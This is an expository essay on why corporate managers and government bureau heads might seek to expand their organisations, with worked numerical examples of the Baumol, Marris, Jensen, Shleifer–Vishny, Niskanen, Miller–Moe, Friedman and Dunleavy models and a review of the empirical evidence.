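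Shareholders are too many and know too little to run the business, so managers run it for them. Economists call this the separation of ownership and control. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) uses the term agency costs for what owners lose because their managers have different interests, including the cost of monitoring them. Penrose's managers expanded when they expected a profit, whereas an empire-builder expands even when this leaves the owners worse off.

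### Sales, growth and staff

Between 1959 and 1964, three economists replaced the profit-maximising firm with a firm whose managers want something else. William Baumol's managers want sales, provided that profits are high enough to keep shareholders quiet. Suppose pumps sell for £100 minus £1 for every pump sold that week, and each costs £40 to make. The weekly profit on $q$ pumps is

$$(100 - q)\,q - 40q = 60q - q^2 .$$

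Profit peaks at £900, with 30 pumps. Sales revenue peaks at £2,500, with 50 pumps, but profit falls to £500. If shareholders insist on at least £800 profit, Baumol's manager makes 40 pumps and sells them for £2,400. A rise in rent would show which kind of manager the firm has. If rent rises by £75 a week, a profit maximiser still makes 30 pumps, because the rent is the same at any output. Baumol's manager can no longer earn £800 profit at 40 pumps, so he cuts back to 35.

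Robin Marris's managers want growth, and the threat of takeover limits how much they can have. A firm that earns a return $r$ on its assets and grows at a rate $g$ has to reinvest part of its earnings, so it can pay out only $r - g$ for each pound of assets. If investors require a return $k$, the ratio of the firm's market value to its assets is

$$v = \frac{r - g}{k - g} .$$

Suppose investors require a 10 per cent return. A firm that earns 14 per cent on its assets and grows at 4 per cent is worth 1.67 times those assets, so $v$ is 1.67. To grow faster, it must enter less profitable markets. At 7 per cent growth it earns 10 per cent, and $v$ falls to 1. At 8 per cent growth it earns 9.5 per cent, and $v$ falls to 0.75. If the assets could be sold for 80 per cent of their value, a raider could then profit by buying the firm, dismissing the manager and selling the assets. Marris's manager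 therefore grows the firm faster than shareholders would like, but keeps growth a little below 8 per cent.

Oliver Williamson thought managers also like spending money on particular things, above all staff. Having more subordinates gives managers status and makes their own positions safer. Their firm may have an overstaffed head office but no more factories or customers than its rivals.

### Cash the business does not need

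Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that empire-building should be worst in firms with a lot of free cash flow, the cash left over after a firm has paid for every project that is worth more than it costs. For example, if a pump company takes in £10 million a year and all such projects would cost it £4 million, its free cash flow is £6 million. If shareholders can earn 10 per cent elsewhere at the same risk, a £6 million factory that brings in £300,000 a year is worth only £3 million to them, so they would be better off receiving the £6 million.

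Managers have several reasons to build the factory anyway. Paying out the money would shrink the resources they control. The next time they needed money, they would also have to ask banks and investors for it and answer questions. Jensen cites Gordon Donaldson, whose study of 12 large American firms concluded that their managers were maximising "corporate wealth". Donaldson meant the cash, credit and other purchasing power at management's disposal, so maximising it comes very close to maximising power.

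Jensen thinks competition is often too weak to curb such waste in businesses that earn unusually high returns, which also produce the most free cash. He therefore recommends debt, because managers who promise a higher dividend can cut it later. If the pump company instead borrows £60 million at 10 per cent to buy back shares, the interest takes the whole £6 million every year, and lenders can go to the bankruptcy court if it isn't paid. However, a bad year may then ruin a sound company. Jensen also expects debt to do little good in fast-growing firms, which have no free cash and must regularly raise money from investors anyway.

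Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold in the 1970s, then consumption fell, leaving the industry with too much capacity while it was very profitable. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring, although what the industry found was worth an estimated 90 cents or less for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Exxon bought an office equipment maker, and Mobil bought a retailer. Jensen ranks such purchases among the least successful of the decade, though he attributes this partly to bad luck.

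Share prices moved as he would expect. When companies replaced shares with debt, their share price rose by an average of 21.9 per cent in two days, and when they replaced debt with shares, it fell by 9.9 per cent. Tax explains some of this, because companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits. *Free Cash Flow and Stockholder Gains in Going Private Transactions* (1989) reports that, among 263 buyouts that took firms off the stock market between 1980 and 1987, undistributed cash was significantly related to the decision to go private.

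### Becoming hard to replace

Whether a manager wants wealth, fame or a company aeroplane, he first needs to keep his job, which is a small-scale case of instrumental convergence. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, ask how he would secure his position, whatever his final aims. They argue that he puts the firm's money into assets he can run better than anyone who might replace him. For example, the head of a railway with spare cash upgrades the railway, even if shareholders would gain more from a dividend, because his skills are more valuable to a bigger railway.

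In their model, the firm's profits depend on the investment $I$ and on who manages the firm. Suppose, in millions of pounds, that profits before the cost of the investment are worth $20\sqrt{I}$ under the present manager and $16\sqrt{I}$ under the best replacement. Shareholders do best if he invests £100 million, which makes profits worth £200 million and leaves a net value of £100 million. If he invests £144 million, profits are worth £240 million and the net value falls to £96 million. But nobody can recover the money once he has spent it, so the board compares £240 million under him with £192 million under his replacement. His advantage is £48 million, instead of the £40 million it would have been had he invested £100 million. If he can bargain for a quarter of his advantage, in pay or in freedom to run the firm as he likes, the larger investment gains him £2 million, while his 1 per cent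 of the shares loses about £60,000.

This theory predicts uneven growth. A manager can entrench himself by investing in a specialised plant that loses most of its value on resale. Hiring workers does little to entrench him, because his successor can dismiss them. He may also neglect a business that he runs badly, even if it deserves more money. So the firm can be too big in one line and too small in another, and the problem might not show up in total sales, the measure Baumol used.

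### Eleven firms with a windfall

These theories are hard to test with ordinary company accounts, because a firm with plenty of cash usually has good prospects too, and should be investing. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for cash that was unrelated to a firm's prospects. They began with 110 American companies that had won or lost lawsuits and kept 11 winners, which had received large awards in disputes over past events or products that barely mattered any more. The median award, after tax and legal fees, equalled 22 per cent of the firm's assets.

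Most of the 11 firms had little worth investing in. The median ratio of their market value to the book value of their assets was only 0.52, so managers working for shareholders should have paid most of the money out to them.

| What changed after the award | Median, as a share of the net award |
|---|---|
| Yearly investment in plant and equipment | up 6% |
| Acquisitions over the following years | 101% |
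| Dividends | no increase |
| Share buybacks, compared with earlier years | up 15% |
| Long-term debt | up 15% |
| Cash pay of the top three executives | up 16% |

DASA, which used to make telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business. Within two years it had sold two of its three new businesses. Most of the share buybacks were from large shareholders who might have challenged the managers. Berkey Photo, for instance, paid more than the market price for the shares of an investor who had been planning to raise his stake to 45 per cent.

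Blanchard and colleagues conclude that managers wanted their firms to survive and stay independent under their own leadership. Size seems to have been secondary. Many of the firms closed businesses as well as buying them, and one, UNC Resources, discontinued operations equal to about two-thirds of its assets. Three firms that made no significant acquisitions merged with other companies within three years, so leaving the cash in the bank may have made a takeover bid more likely. The study covers only eleven firms, most of them in poor health, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. But it is hard to see why shareholders would want a failing telephone company to own oil wells, which makes the study unusually direct evidence of managers' motives.

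### Is outside money simply expensive?

Firms may invest more when they have more cash even if their managers are not pursuing size for its own sake. Lenders and new shareholders know less about a project than the managers do, so they charge extra for the risk of being misled. A firm may then have to pass up good projects until it has earned the money itself. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, call this a financing hierarchy, with the firm's own cash as the cheapest source. On this account, a manager who keeps cash and invests it is serving the owners.

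The fall in oil prices in 1986 cut oil companies' cash flow but should have made little difference to the prospects of their other divisions. *Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont 1997) found that these companies significantly reduced investment outside oil, compared with the median firm in each industry. The cuts fell mainly on divisions that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before. Costly outside finance would explain this, since the parent companies had less money of their own to pass on. Jensen's theory would also explain it if the subsidies had been a way of spending spare oil money.

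Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, objects that most of these companies were rich in cash and that few behaved as if they were short of it, which counts against the costly-finance explanation. But Schnure also denies that oil cash flow had much effect on investment in the other divisions. If he is right, there is little effect for either explanation to account for. Either way, the case is weak support for empire-building.

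The surtax that the American government put on firms' retained profits in 1936 and 1937 gives better evidence that outside finance is costly. *Internal Finance and Investment* reports that almost a quarter of 273 manufacturers still kept more than 40 per cent of their earnings, and so paid the highest rates. Investment rose and fell with cash flow in these firms but not in the others. Firms that paid so much to keep their own money presumably would have had to pay even more for outside money. But Jensen's manager would also pay the surtax, because the shareholders bear the cost and he keeps control of what is left.

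Even firms that build up cash may be taking a sensible precaution. Using American data from 1971 to 2019, Almeida and Campello found that firms with poor access to finance saved part of any extra cash flow, while firms with good access did not. Managers who want to build empires should find it easiest to hoard cash where money is plentiful, so this pattern fits caution better than a general desire for control.

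### What sheltered managers do

If fear of takeover restrains managers, as Marris thought, firms should grow faster when that fear goes away. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers much harder. A raider who bought a large stake without the board's consent had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Raiders often relied on such sales to repay their loans.

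Bertrand and Mullainathan used these laws to find out what managers do when they feel safer. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Of two New York factories in the same local economy, one might therefore belong to a protected company incorporated in Delaware and the other to an unprotected company incorporated in California. They compared changes in such factories, using 224,188 yearly observations from 1976 to 1995.

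Protected companies closed or sold fewer factories. A factory normally had about a 9 per cent chance of being closed or sold each year, and the laws reduced this by about 2.5 percentage points. But the companies also built and bought fewer factories. Normally, about 6.5 per cent of factories were newly built or bought each year, and this fell by about 2 percentage points. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and there was no statistically significant change in the number of factories, employment, capital or output. The number of factories fell by an estimated 0.7 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so the average company can't have expanded much. Factory workers' wages rose by about 1 per cent, while productivity and the return on capital fell slightly.

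Bertrand and Mullainathan think the average manager prefers a quiet life, avoiding both the union fight that comes with closing a factory and the months of difficult work needed to open one. The exception was head office, where pay rose by about 4 per cent and staff by roughly 9 to 12 per cent. This fits Williamson's theory, though the figures come from only four census years and the lower staff estimate is barely statistically significant.

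Studies of takeovers often find managers who behave like empire-builders. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that these studies look only at firms that buy other firms, and so pick out managers who like buying. The windfall study suggests that some managers may instead make acquisitions to keep their own firms from being acquired. A law that protects firms from takeover would then remove a reason to expand.

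Managers also need weak competition to get away with being lazy. Giroud and Mueller found in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* that after states passed the same antitakeover laws, firms' performance fell and their wages and overheads rose only in industries with little competition.

Since the 1980s, large companies have become more willing to pay out their cash. The Roosevelt Institute's *Disgorge the Cash* (2015) reports that the once strong link between American firms' cash flow and their investment had disappeared over the previous 30 years, and that payouts to shareholders had taken its place. The institute, a think tank, regrets this because it thinks firms now borrow to enrich investors instead of to improve the business. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz, 2025) is more favorable and credits Jensen with helping to make American companies better governed.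 *Agency cost of free cash flow, capital allocation, and payouts* (DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner, 2025) reports that companies mature enough to be distributing cash now dominate the stock market by value and by earnings. Jensen's oil companies would be a poor guide to such firms. If managers do want size for its own sake, lenders and shareholders can evidently do a good deal to restrain them.

### Do bigger firms pay for size or for talent?

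Chief executives of large companies earn more than those of small ones, but this could happen even if no board rewarded managers for making their firms bigger. Large companies have more to gain from a good manager. Someone who can raise profits by 1 per cent is worth £10,000 a year to a firm that earns £1 million, and £10 million to a firm that earns £1 billion. If companies compete for able managers, the largest will outbid the rest, and pay will rise with size.

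Jensen relies on a different finding, by Kevin Murphy, that executives' pay rises when their own firm's sales grow. This is better evidence of an incentive to expand, because it compares pay within the same firm over time. But sales may grow because the manager is good, and the higher pay may reward that skill. The firms that won lawsuits provide a little evidence against this explanation. Their executives' cash pay rose by a median of 84 per cent after awards that depended more on lawyers than on good management. So part of managers' pay depends on how much money they handle. A better test would track executives' pay after acquisitions that made their companies larger but less valuable.

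### Motives at the top, rules further down

In the models of Baumol, Marris and Williamson, managers directly optimise for goals that differ from the owners'. The buybacks at the firms that won lawsuits look equally deliberate, since nobody buys out a troublesome shareholder at a premium out of habit. So planning by top managers probably explains most of the expansion at their level that harms owners, although these managers more often aim to stay in charge than to run a bigger company.

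Some of the pressure to grow arises below top management, from arrangements that nobody designed for that purpose. Jensen, citing work by George Baker, notes that firms tend to reward middle managers with promotions instead of yearly bonuses. Suppose a company has 100 supervisors and ten managers, and one manager leaves each year, so one supervisor can be promoted. If the company grows by 10 per cent, it needs an eleventh manager, and two supervisors can be promoted that year. Every ambitious supervisor therefore has a reason to favour expansion, and so does the personnel director who has to keep them from leaving. Each of them may be planning a career carefully, but the bias towards growth comes from the promotion system, which existed before they joined.

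Capital budgets provide the clearest case of a stored rule. In a study of companies with several divisions, Stulz and a co-author found that investment in the smallest division rose and fell with the cash flow of the others. They found no sign that companies gave more to divisions in industries with better opportunities. They call this tendency to keep each division's share of the investment budget the same "bureaucratic rigidity". If a pump company always gives its repair division a tenth of the budget, it will buy the division new vans after a good year for pumps, whether or not anyone needs repairs. A division can grow this way for years even if no manager wants to run a bigger one.

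Budget rules can also hold managers back. Shleifer and Vishny note that even companies with plenty of money set strict spending limits for their divisions and demand returns above the market rate. A £1 million project that earns £120,000 a year is worthwhile if money costs 10 per cent, but a head office that demands 15 per cent will turn it down. Shleifer and Vishny see this as a sensible defence against division heads who ask for too much, but the rule also rejects good projects from division heads who have never asked for more than they need.

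## Why would a government bureau seek the largest budget?

To get more money, the head of a government bureau has to persuade a legislature, whereas a division head in a firm has to persuade a head office that seeks profit. Neither the bureau head nor the legislators may keep any money the bureau saves. A pure bureau also doesn't sell its work by the unit, so no market price shows what that work is worth or should cost. The best-known economic model of a bureau head grew out of models of sales-seeking managers, as Conybeare (1984) notes in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*.

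Two American economists had already written about officials as people looking after their careers. Gordon Tullock's *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) dealt with ambitious officials who rise by pleasing their superiors. Anthony Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) sorted officials into types, including climbers who want promotion, conservers who want to keep what they have, and zealots who are devoted to a particular policy. Downs expected climbers to dominate a young bureau and press for a larger budget to help their careers. He expected conservers to make up more of the staff as the bureau aged.

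William Niskanen, then a defence analyst, thought these books had not worked out what happens between a bureau and its political sponsor (Niskanen 1996, *A Reassessment*). He also recalls there that some of his best friends were civil servants, and that they were clever, hard-working and loyal to their organisations. So he looked for an explanation in the incentives and limits that officials face, rather than in anything unusual about their characters.

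### An offer to take or leave

In his 1968 model, Niskanen assumed that an official maximises her bureau's total budget because it brings her pay and power. He thought this would also be true of an official who cares little about money and mainly wants to make changes in the public interest, since a bigger budget makes changes easier.

Suppose a bureau inspects bridges, starting with the most dangerous, so that each inspection is worth a little less to the legislature than the one before. If the bureau carries out $Q$ inspections a year, the last one is worth

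$$V = a - bQ .$$

Adding up the value of every inspection gives the most that the legislature would pay for the whole programme, if the alternative were no inspections at all:

$$B = aQ - \tfrac{b}{2}Q^2 .$$

The least that the bureau can spend on the programme is

$$TC = cQ + dQ^2 ,$$

so the average inspection costs at least $c + dQ$. This average rises with $Q$ because a bureau that needs more engineers has to pay all of them more.

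Because the bureau knows its own costs and the legislature doesn't, the bureau offers a single package, such as a set number of inspections for a set sum, which the legislature can only accept or refuse. Niskanen credits Tullock with seeing how much power such an offer gives whoever makes it. A shopper might be willing to pay £1 for a first melon, 60p for a second and 20p for a third. If melons cost 20p each, she buys three for 60p, which is £1.20 less than the most she would have paid. A shopkeeper who sells melons only in bags of three can charge her the full £1.80, leaving her with no gain.

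The bureau wants the largest $B$ it can get, but it must also be able to deliver what it has promised, so $B$ can't be less than $TC$. If costs are the tighter limit, the bureau expands until the budget only just covers them. Setting $B$ equal to $TC$ gives

$$Q = \frac{2(a-c)}{b+2d} .$$

If demand is the tighter limit, the bureau expands until one more inspection would be worth nothing to the legislature and so add nothing to the budget. That happens where $V = 0$, or

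$$Q = \frac{a}{b} .$$

Niskanen worked an example with $a = 200$, $b = 1$, $c = 75$ and $d = 0.25$. If money is counted in thousands of pounds, the first inspection is worth about £200,000 and each further one £1,000 less. Private inspectors in a competitive industry would carry out 100 inspections at £100,000 each. They would charge £10 million for work worth £15 million, so the public would gain £5 million. The bureau carries out 166.7 inspections on a budget of about £19.4 million. The inspections are worth exactly that much, so the public gains nothing.

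This bureau carries out too many inspections. The last one costs about £158,000 and is worth about £33,000. The bureau can afford it because the legislature has paid the full value of the early inspections, which are worth far more than they cost. The bureau spends this surplus on less and less useful inspections until it runs out. An auditor would still find no waste, because the bureau needs every pound for the inspections it carries out.

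Now suppose a bridge collapses, and the legislature comes to value the first inspection at £400,000, so that $a = 400$. Demand becomes the tighter limit. The bureau carries out 400 inspections on a budget of £80 million, although it could do them for £70 million. It still overproduces, since the last inspection costs £275,000 and is worth nothing. It also has £10 million left over, but doing more inspections wouldn't win it a larger budget. If it handed the money back, the legislature would learn that the work costs less than it had paid. So the bureau spends the surplus, for instance by hiring staff it doesn't need.

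With these figures, the bureau switches from one condition to the other when $a$ reaches 300. Niskanen thought this could explain why bureaus both try hard to cut costs and waste enormous sums, a combination that had puzzled Tullock. A new bureau with barely enough money has to find the cheapest way of working, because any saving lets it expand. Older bureaus, or those facing a rapid rise in demand, "couldn't care less".

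A bureau therefore has much to gain from persuading people that they need it. If $a$ rises from 200 to 300, a competitive industry's output rises from 100 inspections to 180, while the bureau's rises from 167 to 300 and its budget from £19.4 million to £45 million. Niskanen expected officials to spend much of their time on promotion, with help from their suppliers. In the original example, the engineers earn about £3.5 million more than the minimum they would accept for the work, compared with £1.25 million more in a competitive industry.

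As Conybeare points out, however, this theory explains why a budget is too large, not why it grows. If demand and costs stay the same, the bridge bureau asks for £19.4 million every year. It expands only if the legislature wants more, the bureau's costs fall or the bureau gets better at bargaining.

### Can the bureau take the whole gain?

Conybeare's main criticism is that Niskanen gives the bureau a power that sellers rarely have. An all-or-nothing offer has the same effect as perfect price discrimination, which here means charging the legislature the most it would pay for each inspection. Niskanen compares the bureau with a private monopoly that carries out only 50 inspections, but he doesn't let the monopoly make all-or-nothing offers. If it could, it would carry out about 83. So part of the contrast between bureaus and private firms comes from an assumption about bargaining, not from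 public ownership.

Earl Thompson, who reviewed Niskanen's book in 1973, suggested a simple defence for the legislature. It doesn't know the bureau's costs, but it knows what the last inspection is worth to it, so it can offer that price for every inspection. If the bureau proposes 167 inspections, the last is worth £33,000, and the legislature offers that price for each of them, or about £5.6 million in total. The bureau can't do the work for so little, so it has to come down to 100 inspections at £100,000 each, which is the competitive result.

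After the bridge collapse, the same defence, a flat price per inspection, would lead to too few inspections. The legislature would offer nothing per inspection for 400, because the last would be worth nothing. The bureau would get its largest budget, £40 million, by carrying out 200 inspections at £200,000 each, whereas a competitive industry would carry out 260. The work would cost only £25 million, so the bureau could still waste £15 million. A flat price can stop a bureau from overproducing without making it efficient.

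Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, give the legislature a larger role. They find it odd that Niskanen's legislature reveals the most it would pay and lets the bureau choose, when real legislatures make the final decision. In their model, a committee pays a flat price per unit and can oversee the bureau in two ways. It can reveal how much it would buy at each price, which leads to the results just described, or it can conceal this and make the bureau first state how much it would supply at each price.

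The second method gives a budget-maximising official a reason to tell the truth. Whatever the price is, she gets the largest budget by promising as many inspections as that price will cover. Her list of promises therefore shows the bureau's true average cost at each level of output. The committee can then pick the combination it likes best, which in the original example is 83 inspections for £8 million. The legislature gains £5.2 million, and the bureau has no surplus money to waste.

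Miller and Moe put the ideal number of inspections at 83. Conybeare says that they have misunderstood competitive supply and that the benchmark should be 100. Niskanen's bureau does far too many by either standard. The right benchmark depends on why costs rise. If the bureau has to pay all its engineers more, the extra pay is a gain to them rather than a loss to society, which favours 100. If extra inspections are harder to carry out, 83 is right.

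Niskanen made his legislature so passive because legislators who sit on a bureau's committee tend to want more of its output than their colleagues do. Miller and Moe test this by dividing the legislature into three equal groups that pay equal taxes. If the committee's group accounts for two-thirds of the demand and the middle group for the other third, the bureau again carries out 167 inspections, whichever method of oversight the committee uses. The committee wants more than that, and the middle group will vote for anything even slightly better than no inspections.

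But if demand is even more lopsided, the bureau shrinks. If the middle group accounts for only a quarter of the demand, it will approve at most 100 inspections, and if its share falls to an eighth, it will approve none, however much the committee and the bureau want them. Miller and Moe think spending such as agricultural subsidies and urban renewal might run into this problem unless legislators trade votes.

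The flat price is itself a rule of thumb, and Miller and Moe think committees often use such rules. In a dispute over aircraft for supporting ground troops, for example, the committee knew the price of each type, such as $4.6 million for a Harrier, and could order as many as it liked. If the committee drops its flat price and reveals its demand, the bureau can take the whole gain by claiming that each possible programme costs almost exactly what the committee would pay for it.

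Miller and Moe add that the rule restrains the bureau even if nobody adopted it for that purpose. A committee may pay by the unit out of habit, or because its members don't know how the bureau's costs behave. A stored rule can therefore hold back an official who is deliberately trying to expand the bureau, whereas in the pump firm a stored rule produced growth that nobody had planned.

Niskanen accepted much of this. In his 1996 reassessment, he wrote that committees are certainly not passive, and that he had himself been an active reviewer of budgets for the president. But he didn't think committees guarded the public's money neutrally. A legislator who spends months exposing waste gets only a tiny share of the saving, so she has little reason to try. She can gain more by threatening the bureau with closer scrutiny and accepting jobs or contracts for her district. On this view, the bureau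 and its committee bargain mainly over how to divide the surplus between them.

He also admitted that his model wrongly assumes the legislature gets nothing if it refuses the bureau's offer, a mistake he felt he should have avoided as a former budget official. Real negotiations usually start from a base, often last year's budget. If the legislature can refuse and still get last year's 100 inspections for £10 million, it already gains £5 million, and the bureau's offer has to leave it at least that much. With Niskanen's figures, the bureau then can't expand at all. A base can also push spending up over time, but that has more to do with budget rules than with officials' motives.

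### Would you rather run a big budget or a free one?

In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman argues that officials should care about their surplus rather than the total budget that Niskanen's official seeks. The surplus is the budget minus the least it would cost to do what they have promised. Friedman imagines two officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and his office. Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Friedman expects most people to prefer Bernie's job.

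Friedman wondered whether anyone else had suggested this. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had, in *Toward a general theory of managerial discretion* (1974). They called the surplus the discretionary budget. An official who wants to maximise it stops expanding when the next inspection would cost more than it is worth, because from then on each one eats into the money she can spend freely. She therefore chooses

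$$Q = \frac{a-c}{b+2d} ,$$

which is half as many as in the first of Niskanen's two cases. If the bureau can still make an all-or-nothing offer, the bridge figures become:

| What the official maximises | Demand ($a$) | Inspections | Budget | Minimum cost | Free to spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 200 | 167 | £19.4m | £19.4m | £0 |
| Discretionary budget | 200 | 83 | £13.2m | £8.0m | £5.2m |
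| Total budget | 400 | 400 | £80.0m | £70.0m | £10.0m |
| Discretionary budget | 400 | 217 | £63.2m | £28.0m | £35.2m |

An official who wants the largest total budget runs a bureau that carries out too many inspections, but does so efficiently unless demand is very high. An official who wants the largest discretionary budget asks for less money and carries out a reasonable number of inspections, but overspends on each one. She may carry out too few if the legislature can resist all-or-nothing offers.

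The discretionary budget is also a much better measure of power than the total budget. At the lower level of demand, the official in Niskanen's original model has the larger total budget but no choice about how to spend any of it. An official who maximises the discretionary budget instead has £5.2 million to spend on extra staff, better offices or favours to legislators.

Niskanen came to this view in stages. In a 1975 article, according to his reassessment, he described an official who cares about both the discretionary budget and the bureau's output. By 1996 he thought economists should stop assuming that officials maximise their total budget and assume instead that they maximise their discretionary budget. His theory had treated waste as a special case, which bothered him from the start because he saw waste nearly everywhere. He also suspected that his years working in defence had misled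 him. Military officers can usually rise only within their own service, so they have more reason to want it to grow than officials who can move to another department.

Friedman's example doesn't quite show that the total budget is unimportant to officials, though. Abe's budget is ten times as large as Bernie's, which may give him a higher grade and a better chance of promotion. The paper makers will also be more eager to please him. Researchers have to use personnel records to find out whether officials' pay and careers depend on the size of their budgets.

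Some officials, whom Downs calls zealots, care about what the bureau produces rather than money or comfort, so they would cut waste to carry out more inspections. Niskanen treats his original model as a special case that applies to them. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), by 1991 he had acknowledged that some officials are zealots and said he had been a zealot for efficiency when he worked in government. But he thinks they usually lose, because their colleagues and the politicians above them want the money for other things.

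### Do senior officials want interesting work instead?

In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy also assumed that officials look after themselves, but he argued that senior officials care less about the size of their bureau than about the kind of work they do. They like to advise ministers, work in small teams of able colleagues and be close to where politicians make decisions. Running a large workforce that deals with the public brings them routine, complaints and disputes with unions. So they try to reshape the bureau around the work they prefer, which Dunleavy called bureau-shaping.

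Suppose £15 million of the bridge bureau's £19.4 million pays for 300 inspectors, and another 20 people advise the minister on transport policy. The head of the bureau could contract out all the inspections to a private company for the same £15 million. An official who cared only about the total budget would be indifferent, because it wouldn't change. One who liked having many subordinates would refuse. Dunleavy's official would welcome the plan, because it would leave her with just the 20 advisers and access to the minister.

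Dunleavy distinguishes several budgets within one agency. The core budget pays for the agency's own staff and running costs. The bureau budget also includes the agency's payments to private firms and individuals, such as contractors or pensioners, and the programme budget adds money that the agency passes on to other public bodies. Junior staff gain mostly from the core budget, which provides their jobs and chances of promotion. Senior officials may gain some prestige from a larger bureau budget, but hardly anything from money that another public body will spend.

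Budget campaigns also face a collective action problem. If the bridge bureau wins another £2 million, dozens of junior inspectors may benefit, but the head and her deputies have to write the case, defend it before the committee and take the blame if it fails. Each of them may prefer to leave the work to someone else. Niskanen treats the bureau as though one person decided for it, so this problem doesn't arise in his model.

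Dunleavy's theory could become too easy to confirm, because a supporter could call any growth budget-seeking and any shrinkage bureau-shaping. He reduces that risk by predicting how different types of agency will behave. He expects more pressure to expand in agencies that deliver services with their own staff, because they have large core budgets, than in agencies that mainly send out pension payments, which have little to gain from a larger total budget. The theory is also mostly about senior officials in central government, so it may not apply as well to a fire chief, who may have no minister to advise.

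Under bureau-shaping, an organisation can lose staff while its leaders gain influence. The head of the smaller bridge bureau has fewer people under her, but she may have more say over which bridges the government builds. Someone who tracked only budgets or payrolls would miss any such gain. She acts no less deliberately than Niskanen's official.

### Three ways to change the incentives

The first of three remedies Niskanen proposed in 1968 was to make bureaus compete. Governments usually merge bureaus that do similar work, which he thought "diabolically designed" to increase their inefficiency and budgets. He wanted legislatures to set up new bureaus and let existing ones do each other's work. If the roads department could also inspect bridges, the legislature could move inspections to whichever bureau did them for less. Rules like those against business cartels would stop the bureaus from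 dividing the work between them.

Miller and Moe agree that competition between bureaus would help if the committee represents the legislature fairly, because competing bureaus reveal one another's costs. If the committee is made up of enthusiasts, competition makes much less difference, and in the extreme case none. Conybeare adds that competing bureaus may spend money advertising themselves to politicians.

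The second remedy was to pay officials for saving money. For example, the salaries of the top 5 per cent of a bureau's staff could fall as its budget rose for a given output. Politicians would still decide how many inspections they wanted, but officials would no longer profit from making them expensive. The legislature would need a good measure of output, or officials could raise their pay by doing quick and careless inspections. The scheme would also help show whether officials expand their bureaus by plan or by habit, because it changes their incentives.

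Niskanen's third remedy was for government to keep paying for the service but buy it from private firms. Miller and Moe warn that a firm with no competitors would do too little. In the original bridge example, a profit-seeking contractor paid a flat price would carry out 50 inspections if the committee reveals its demand and about 63 if it doesn't. A bureau under the same committee would carry out 100 and 83 respectively, and the public would gain more. Their advice changes if enthusiasts dominate the committee while the middle group remains representative, because the contractor's incentive to do too little then offsets the committee's demand for too much.

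Conybeare expects that selling a bureau would often change its output less than Niskanen's model implies. Much of what a bureau owns, such as a telephone exchange or a postal sorting machine, has no other use, and its staff may have skills that few other employers want, so a new owner would save little by cutting production, at least until the equipment wore out.

Several American states and Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain later experimented with privatisation, and Niskanen says that work like his on bureaus helped inspire them. In 1996 he still thought that privatising many services would benefit the public, but he had come to doubt that legislators would vote for it, because they would lose their share of the surplus that a bureau generates.

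## Do officials in fact try to maximise their budgets?

In Niskanen's account of the bridge bureau, the head of the bureau gains from a larger budget, wants one, asks for one, and gets it from the legislature. Any of these four claims could be true without the others. An official may want more money but think it unwise to ask. Another may ask every year because her staff expect her to, even though she thinks the bureau is big enough.

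A growing budget is poor evidence for any one of the four claims, because it seems to confirm them all. If the bridge bureau gets 10 per cent more this year, its head may have campaigned for the money, or a collapsed bridge may need replacing. The political scientist Leif Lewin complained in 1991 that researchers had tested the budget-maximising hypothesis less systematically than theories about voters and elections, according to VoegelinView's review of his book *Self-Interest and Public Interest in Western Politics*. Most existing tests bear on only one or two of the claims.

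### Does running a bigger agency pay?

Salary is the easiest gain to measure. In *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, Johnson and Libecap (1989) found no significant positive link between the growth of American federal agencies and the salaries of their white-collar staff. *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (Johnson and Libecap, 1994) gives the details. Using a sample of 15,000 employees in 45 agencies, they estimated how much pay rose in each agency between 1980 and 1985, after allowing for differences between the staff, and checked whether it rose more in the agencies that grew. Only one of their many tests showed a significant positive effect. In that test, doubling an agency's size raised salaries by 4.4 per cent relative to an agency that hadn't grown. The effect was no longer significant when they left out the Department of Defense.

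Niskanen was mainly thinking of people at the top. *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy* (Johnson and Libecap, 1994) found an even smaller effect among senior administrative and professional staff alone, whose pay rose by about 3.3 per cent when their agency doubled in size. An official who earns £60,000 would get roughly £2,000 more a year for doubling her agency, and £200 for a more realistic expansion of 10 per cent. Agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees paid about 1 per cent more than those with over 100,000.

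The pay rules explain most of this. Federal white-collar staff are on a national pay scale, which Congress usually raises by the same percentage for everyone. Congress also caps the salaries of senior career officials. Promotion depends heavily on seniority, so many people move up whether or not their agency grows. Outsiders can enter at most grades and compete for any new posts. In large private firms, by contrast, pay tends to rise faster when the organisation grows. Johnson and Libecap think Congress chose to guard against empire-building by cutting the link between agency size and salary, rather than by watching agencies more closely.

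But an average can hide a large gain for a few people. If the bridge bureau doubles and needs a second deputy head, one person gets a big promotion while the average salary hardly moves. An ambitious official might campaign for years hoping to be that person. The figures also cover only five years in one country, and the result could be quite different in a civil service that sets each manager's grade by the number of people under her.

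Niskanen's official also wants power, patronage and, as VoegelinView points out, perquisites and a public reputation, none of which the salary studies measure. But the economists Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe noted in 1975 that some officials move from larger units to smaller ones, which would be odd if size were the main attraction of the job.

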